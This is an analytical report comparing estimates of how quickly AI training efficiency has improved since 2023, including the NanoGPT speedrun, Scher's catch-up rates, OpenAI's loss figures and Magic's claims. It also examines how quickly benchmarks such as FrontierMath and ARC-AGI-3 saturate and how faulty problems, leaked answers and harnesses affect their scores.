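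Muon is the best example of a contest idea that spread. Its developers worked out several of its details in an earlier race on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They then used it in the NanoGPT contest, and varunneal notes that the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Methods developed in races that take minutes can evidently be useful in training runs that take weeks. The contest's organizers are more doubtful about tricks that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the confidence of its predictions.

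### A recipe fitted to one target

After two years of tuning, the record recipe suits this one task so closely that good general methods can fail on it. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of changes in spring 2026. Several newer optimizers did not help, including AdEMAMix, which had come first in one broader comparison. AdEMAMix keeps a running average over tens of thousands of training steps, but the whole run lasts about 1,500.

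Other ideas failed for reasons that had little to do with learning. For example, training on short passages first and longer ones later saved time per step, but the software had to recompile the program each time the length changed, and recompiling took more time than the shorter passages saved.

Their one success added 36 adjustable numbers to the model. These control how much of a token's own information each part of the attention mechanism removes from its output, since the network already carries that information elsewhere. The change lowered the loss just enough that they could drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled steps, which saved a little over half a second. Without the change, the shortened run ended with a loss of 3.283, just above the limit.

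AI systems' improvements to the contest record have been similarly narrow. In a second study, METR (2026) gave several language models up to $10,000 each to improve a record of about 86 seconds. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved it by about 1.5% and 1%. The contest's maintainer judged some of their changes useful but would have rejected others, including one that froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. He described the models' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models.

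Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power, ran AI agents on a related contest in which only the optimizer and a few settings may change. The agents used about 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 runs, and their best result cut training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

### The cost of finding the recipe

At $24 an hour for the machine, the 77-second record run costs about 50 cents, compared with $18 for the 45-minute version. Neither price includes the work of finding the recipe. METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours into the contest by April 2026, worth roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour. The estimate is rough because it relies on a language model's guesses from the code, corrected with two contestants' recollections of six records. It also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers the contestants used. Both contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas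 that failed.

Copying published techniques cost much less than inventing new ones. Each 1% of extra speed cost about $200 in labour before the 19th record, when contestants were mostly copying, and has cost about $2,500 since. Comparing individual records, METR finds that an invented change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

The GPT-2 figures also leave out the cost of research. The $43,000 covers one week of training but not the experiments and salaries that led up to it, and the $73 excludes seven years of other people's research. The 600-fold drop is therefore a fair measure of how much cheaper it has become to repeat GPT-2's training, but a poor guide to the cost of reaching a new capability for the first time.

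## How fast training efficiency has improved since 2023

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold a year covers 2012 to 2023, before the first reasoning models. People still use it as a current rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, pools it with three other estimates, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2- to 6-fold a year. Estimates from models released since 2023 are mostly higher, at up to 60-fold a year. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things and partly because a few choices in the calculation greatly change the result.

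### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can tell which word a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 scores 1.60, the reasoning model o1 scores 2.28, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year over these years, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

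Part of that improvement came from larger training runs. Their equation, capability = k × log F + b, separates the effect of training compute, F, from the quality of methods and data, b. The log is natural, and the slope k averaged 0.168 across the Llama models, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. For the leading models, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore match last year's capability with k × log F lower by 0.297. Dividing by k shows that log F falls by 1.77, which cuts the compute needed by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

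On these figures, better software accounts for roughly 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year. Compute would have to grow about 4.4-fold a year to account for the rest, which is close to the fivefold growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest training runs. The two growth rates are partly bound to agree, because b is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute.

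The weak point of the estimate is k, which is how much capability rises with training compute, because the three Llama generations give very different yearly compute savings, with confidence intervals that together run from 1- to 50-fold. A lower k raises the estimate because it attributes more of the improvement to software and makes each unit of capability equivalent to more compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried other versions of the calculation:

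| Version | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from Llama | 6 | 1–50 |
| Models with the highest b, k from Llama | 9 | 3–40 |
| Distilled models included, Qwen 2.5 added to the Llama families | 5 | not stated |
| One line through all models to find k | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Cheapest later models at each level of capability | 10 | 2–400 |

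Compute and release date rise together, so the single line underestimates the rate and the regression is unreliable. It is not obvious which version is best, and the choice changes the estimate about sevenfold.

A more direct check compares models with nearly equal training compute. Capability at a fixed budget typically rose by about 0.4 units a year, a little more than the 0.3 in the main calculation, but results for individual budgets ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

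Developers might also have raised scores by training for particular benchmarks. To check, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared recent benchmarks that leading companies had reported in their announcements with others that the companies had not reported. Models seemed only 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress and could be due to chance. Training for individual benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain most of the trend. There could still be a broader bias, since developers may train for whole types of task that are easy to score.

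The main calculation also assumes that better software raises b and leaves k unchanged, so the saving is the same at every budget. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test this. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which capability equals compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality stops helping once it matches compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 would multiply capability by ten, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 would add nothing. If the real relationship is even slightly like this, a sixfold yearly saving measured while budgets were growing would overstate progress on a fixed budget.

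### Following the cheapest models

The highest recent estimates come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published in December 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.

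| Index score | Models that set a record for low compute | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | about 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 55 | 2 | 11 |
| 60 | 2 | 6 |

The median is 16-fold a year. Scher's 60-fold figure is rounded up from 57-fold, which he got by averaging the logarithms of the savings with subjective weights. He gave no weight to the three highest scores because each had only two models.

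That average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45. Without it, and with the other weights unchanged, the average is about 25-fold. The line starts in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, according to the estimates. As Scher acknowledges, nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week. The line covers less than seven months, so converting it to a yearly rate magnifies any error.

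Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model drove the results. Many people think the developers of those two models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later developer could use much less just by being competent. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of only two models, and preferred the median.

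His suggestion to report two rates is good, whatever the effect of Grok 3 on the average. One rate would describe catching up with models such as Grok and Llama, and the other catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute developers need for the same capability differs by a factor of up to 61, while improvements shared across the industry reduced it by a factor of only 7.5 over the period studied. If that is right, the choice of starting model can matter more than years of industry-wide progress.

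Errors in the compute estimates can also bias the result, because this method selects the model that used the least compute at each level. Underestimating a model's compute may create a false record, while overestimating it usually just keeps the model from being selected. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because the estimates for a couple of models were wrong, and he then corrected them.

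The four lines for the lowest scores, from 5 to 20, make the later savings look bigger than they were because they all start with a model as large as GPT-4. Older models probably reached some of those scores first, but they lack either a compute estimate or an index score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate.

Shah gives further reasons to expect an overestimate: newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen their questions, and reasoning models do extra computation each time they answer. Scher counts only training compute, and generally only pretraining. He thinks the cost of answering rarely matters for catastrophic misuse, citing a paper in which a successful computer exploit cost about $24. Even if he is right, a developer that trains a model with a tenth of the compute but uses more for every answer has not cut its total compute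 tenfold.

Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The latter came out about seven and a half months later, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and was clearly better with its reasoning mode on. Matching the older model's capability with a tenth of the compute in that time would mean training efficiency improved about 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to use, because it writes many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. Without post-training, the two models had nearly equal scores, so there also seems to be a large saving in pretraining compute. Both models come from one developer, though, and Scher chose them partly because they were unusually efficient.

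Scher's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold gain in efficiency, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200. To make it testable, he used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as a baseline, which had scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction, so by the end of the exchange they disagreed much less about the number than about the method. Checking the forecasts requires scores on the version of the index that Scher and Shah used, because its mix of benchmarks changes.

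### A best guess of tenfold a year

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed published estimates of how fast training efficiency improves, including his own. Their intervals ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, for example, estimated a threefold yearly improvement, with an interval of 2 to 40. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. His guess covers all training, including post-training, and he says he might revise it from one day to the next.

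He finds it reassuring that different approaches are all consistent with savings of several-fold a year. But the approaches are not fully independent, because they all use observations of released models, many of those models' compute figures are guesses, and the benchmarks overlap. Their agreement is better evidence that the rate is above twofold than that it is close to tenfold.

Ho also makes a simpler comparison, between GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025. The two models took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects. Ho used the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach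 a given score fell about 2- to 5-fold a year.

Over five years, those rates imply a total saving of between 32- and 3,125-fold, so even this simple comparison is very uncertain. It has only a starting point and an end point, so it can't show whether progress sped up after 2023. Some of the saving may also be compute that OpenAI used elsewhere, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model that may have learned from a larger one, while the comparison line uses only models that answer without extended reasoning.

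### What reasoning models added

Reasoning models are the most important change since 2023 that older estimates leave out. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to estimate how much more training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. For early reasoning models, their estimate was roughly ten times as much on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They say the improvement was as large as the one from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

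A tenfold gain in mathematics does not carry over to every task. Working through a problem at length helps a model with algebra but does little to help it recall an obscure date. If one new method brings a tenfold gain in mathematics and the next brings a tenfold gain in using a web browser, no task has seen a hundredfold gain. Multiplying such gains together, as people often do with pretraining improvements, exaggerates progress.

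The gain from reasoning training also depends on the model's size. Ho thinks this training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even though it became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. This makes it similar to the scale-dependent architecture changes that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

Even for one task and one model, estimates of training compute are incomplete because companies publish very little about how much they use for post-training. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in his data, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. As this share grows, estimates that count only pretraining will overstate how much compute new models save. Ho found only one yearly rate for post-training improvements, an informal estimate of threefold that Anthropic's safety policy gives without explanation.

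Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models sped up progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues found an acceleration on their capability scale in April 2024, when the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.35 units to 0.69. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the acceleration began several months before the first of these models, and in tests on simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

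### OpenAI's loss figures

Loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. Leading AI companies rarely publish how their pretraining loss has changed, but OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* does, using a sample of the company's own code as the test text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses to argue for using loss as a shared measure for setting limits on AI development.

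| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

The figures fall unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss then began falling with GPT-5.3, and fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although it says AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

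Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. On the Rosetta Stone scale, capability rose by 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At the average slope for Llama models, getting the same improvement from scale alone would have taken about 500 times as much compute. That figure is a long extrapolation from a doubtful slope, but it illustrates how much progress a measure of pretraining can miss.

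Pretraining methods may have kept improving during the flat stretch, because a company can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller model. OpenAI had reasons to do so. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, adds that chips were scarce. Continuing the pattern of hundredfold increases in compute would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many to serve its users.

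A change of tokenizer may also have made the stretch look flatter than it was. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model with a loss of 0.90 would then be a real improvement, even though the graph shows almost none.

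Another weakness is the sample of code, which Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits is small. He also says the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Later models might also do better on a company's own code because they train on more code, or on code more like it, without improving as much at other things.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model, which uses the same tokenizer, on the same sample. The model had a loss of 0.819, which Microsoft puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that other companies can get similar results on the test, but it does not show whether the test correctly measures OpenAI's progress over time.

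Nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach on this code, so the size of the improvement is also hard to judge. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove nearly half of the avoidable error if that minimum were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. Converting any of these figures into a yearly rate of efficiency improvement would also require knowing the training compute behind each model, which is not available.

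### Magic's claim of a tenfold advantage

Magic, a small company building a coding model, gives compute figures. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), it claims that its pretraining is more than ten times as efficient as that of the leading open models. It measures loss in bits per byte of text, which removes the effect of different tokenizers.

According to Magic, a model it trained with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, for about half a million dollars, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 9.7 × 10²⁴. The company fitted a scaling law to its own models and used it to estimate how much compute they would need to match each competitor:

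| Compared with | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 times less | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Magic attributes its gain in training efficiency to tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It tested each change by training three models over a hundredfold range of compute, and kept the change if the trend suggested it would help a large model. This is better than a single small test, since the company says many tricks improved only tiny models.

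Magic says its latest recipe is 505 times as efficient as the one it used in late 2024, including a 24-fold gain between July and September 2026. Part of the improvement, and perhaps much of it, came from catching up with what others already knew, because Magic's 2024 recipe was less efficient than those of all three competitors in the table.

Magic chose its data to favour software and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, and its headline comparison covers only code, research papers and mathematics. It reports the total compute for its own models, but not their size or the amount of training text. The competitors are open models, and newer systems such as Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark already appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, according to Magic's own figures.

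Magic's half-million-dollar model had a low loss, but it was not immediately as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro. After brief reinforcement learning, it solved 31% of a private set of competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%. That comparison is unfair to Magic, because DeepSeek presumably used far more compute for reinforcement learning. A model trained with about ten times as much compute reached 72%.

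The only outside check Magic describes is from Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, which confirmed the competing models' scores. That makes an unfairly low baseline less likely, but it does not verify Magic's own results. Magic's claim is best treated as self-reported, because the test sets are private and Magic had not released the model when it made the claim.

### The estimates compared

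The rates below measure different things, so averaging them would not give a better estimate. Ho and colleagues' older figure and Amodei's guess are included for comparison.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Method | Yearly saving in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pretraining methods and data | Formula fitted to perplexity | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%); 1.5–64 with updated data |
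| Amodei | 2025 | Training methods and more efficient running | Guess from inside a company | 4 | none given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Methods and data, without known distilled models | Joined benchmarks, with the effect of compute taken from Llama | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including distillation and post-training | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 | 2–200 (80%), around a forecast of 20 |
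| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Same as the median | Same lines, with subjective weights | 57 | same forecast |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | 2020–2025 | Gain on MMLU at equal training compute | Comparison of two models | 2–5 | none given |
| Anson Ho | Early 2026 | All training, including post-training | Judgement from the published estimates | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Ho and Berg | Early reasoning models | Gain on science and mathematics benchmarks | Comparison with ordinary models | Single gain of about 10, not a yearly rate | none given |
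| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to 2026 | Pretraining loss on company code | Internal test | No rate, because compute is secret | none given |
| Magic | September 2026 | Pretraining methods and data | Company's own scaling law | Lead of more than 10 over open models, not a yearly rate | none given |

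## How long benchmarks stay hard

Most efficiency estimates for the years since 2023 depend on benchmark scores, and a benchmark is useful only while models still get some of it wrong. In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Anson Ho says most benchmarks now last months, and very good ones perhaps a year or two.

How long a benchmark stays hard depends on how you define the point at which it stops being hard. Some people use the point when a model matches human experts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the point when the best score passes 90%. Sometimes a benchmark's maintainers declare it saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) test statistically whether the top models' scores still differ reliably once they are near the ceiling. They reject human level as a threshold because models can pass it and still differ.

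The choice matters for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in late 2023. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart in which models went from 33% on such questions, close to guessing, to the expert level of 70% within 15 months. Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the best models may still have been below 90% some 20 months after GPQA's release. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks GPQA wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025, after about two years.

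### From MNIST to MMLU

Models took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, seven years on ImageNet and nine months on GLUE, according to Hernandez and Brown. They took about 18 months on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder replacement, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). MMLU, a large collection of academic and professional questions, lasted longer. It came out in September 2020, and the first leading company to announce a score of 90% was Google, for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, more than three years later.

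The big drop therefore came between ImageNet and GLUE, and lifetimes have gone up and down since. Most of MNIST's 15 years also came before AlexNet set off the boom in neural networks. In those years, far fewer people worked on neural networks, and they had far less compute. These are famous examples, though, and people may remember GLUE partly because it lasted so briefly.

### Studies of many benchmarks

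Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). Only about half had results from three or more dates. For the better-documented benchmarks, they plotted the record score over time and sorted the 1,079 curves by shape. The record rose fairly steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then flattened in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before rising sharply in 241.

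A benchmark's curve can flatten because models have reached the ceiling, because researchers have lost interest, or because nobody has found a better method. Some flat stretches may also reflect missing data, since Ott and colleagues estimate that their source contained only about a third of all record results. They included only curves with at least five results over at least a year, which would leave out a benchmark that models mastered in a few months. The study is good evidence that many benchmarks flatten early, but it does not give a typical lifetime.

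Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks that were still in use. For each one, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, roughly how much that difference would vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE. They found S of at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

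That count depends heavily on how they estimate the noise. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the gap is real and S is practically zero. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. That treats the 10,000 questions as 100, which raises the standard error to 4 points and S to 0.78. When they used the actual number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

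The index is also high when five models are tied at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, but concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. They also find that benchmarks with more questions are less saturated, but this result follows partly from the formula, which assumes less noise for larger tests.

### Five recent cases

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the model must find the pattern in a set of examples, while in ARC-AGI-3 it must play a simple game without being told the rules or the goal. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions on more than 100 subjects.

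| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected problems) | 14 months | Above 90%; reportedly declared saturated by its maintainers |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026, OpenAI's own figure) | 16 months | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026, standard software) | under 6 months | Below 90% with this software |
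| SWE-bench Verified | Launched August 2024 | OpenAI's critical audit, February 2026 | 18 months | Faulty, according to OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (January 2025) | 48.4% (February 2026) | 13 months | Below the expert level of about 90% |

On Tier 4, most of the rise came in 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June, on the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 right answers on the 41 private problems Epoch AI normally uses to test models.

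Astra also solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem no AI system had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch AI had once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

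ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months later, scored 7.8%, according to the commentator Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

Part of this steepness comes from the scoring rule, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For each level a model completes, the number of actions a human needs is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs five times as many actions as a person gets 4%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs a quarter more gets 64%. A steady improvement in efficiency can therefore look like a sudden leap. The rule does not explain the whole rise, because Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before.

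Humanity's Last Exam has stayed hard for longer, although its early scores were also low. Its creators thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score was still slightly below that in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

### Faulty problems

A benchmark can stop being informative well before models reach 100%, because some of its official answers may be wrong. 量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected. Epoch AI then used language models to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update ultimately addressed errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch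 AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

If correct answers to all 19 of those problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set. Some of the jump from 31% in January to 75% or more in June may therefore have come from the corrections. Measuring how much would require scoring the January model on the corrected set.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might still score only about 84%. A plateau near that level would reflect the tests more than the models' ability, which is why Akhtar and colleagues cite the audit as a case where flaws in a benchmark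 can look like a limit on ability.

Removing the questions that models can answer makes a test harder, but it can also raise the share of faulty questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts submitted questions, and the organizers automatically rejected any that the models of the day could answer. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and expert reviewers then cut them to 2,500. Suppose 2% of the submissions, or 1,400, had a wrong official answer. Models would rarely give the same wrong answer, so nearly all 1,400 would pass the filter, and the faulty share would rise from 2% to about 11%. Expert review would catch some of these faulty questions. The filter also partly guaranteed low scores at launch, because it kept only questions that models got wrong.

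### Leaked answers and training for the test

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This can happen with any public test, because its questions and answers can end up in the web pages that developers collect. Keeping a test private should help, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They studied only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. A developer may also have access to a private test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

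Developers can also train for a type of question without seeing the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have prepared it with similar puzzles. ARC Prize credits the score to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well when a game used common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that kind of game, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

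One defence against leaks is to use problems that nobody has solved, because there is no answer to leak until someone finds one. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduces 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. 量子位 reports that Astra has solved two of them.

### One model, two scores

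On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue using them. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

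| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The better memory raised the score by 36 to 60 points without new training. It also lowered the cost of the test, because the model needed less work to finish the games. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from preserving reasoning and compressing conversations.

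OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the 99.9% score to claim that the model saturates the benchmark. Critics object that competing developers cannot use the same harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, while the higher one is closer to what Astra can do with suitable software. Neither harness was built for one particular game. Game-specific harnesses can distort scores far more. In an earlier test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a custom harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

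### Whether lifetimes are really getting shorter

Recent benchmarks do not start with higher scores than older ones. Designers now deliberately aim for low scores at launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score 0.1% to 10% at launch and calls a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead. But a low starting score does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay hard for long, because it does not show how much more capable a model must be to score high.

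The formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues use to join benchmarks makes this clearer. Its constant α is larger when a benchmark's questions are more alike in difficulty, and a model's capability must rise by 4.39/α to take its score from 10% to 90%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the rise takes about 8/α years:

| α | Range of difficulty | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
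| 2 | Wide | 4 years |
| 5 | Medium | 1.6 years |
| 10 | Narrow | 10 months |

On a benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty, models fail almost every problem until they are close to the required level, then soon solve almost all of them. Tier 4's rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months would imply an α of about 10 at that rate of improvement. Faster progress in 2026 and the corrected problems could explain part of the rise instead.

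New benchmarks may also be closer to the models' level by the time they come out, because models improve while the benchmarks are being built. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rewrite an existing program by reading its documentation and watching how it behaves. Its main developer, Tom Adamczewski, expected it to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks before its release. One was to rewrite a text-formatting program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code, which he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that benchmark difficulty has risen along with model capability, though they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

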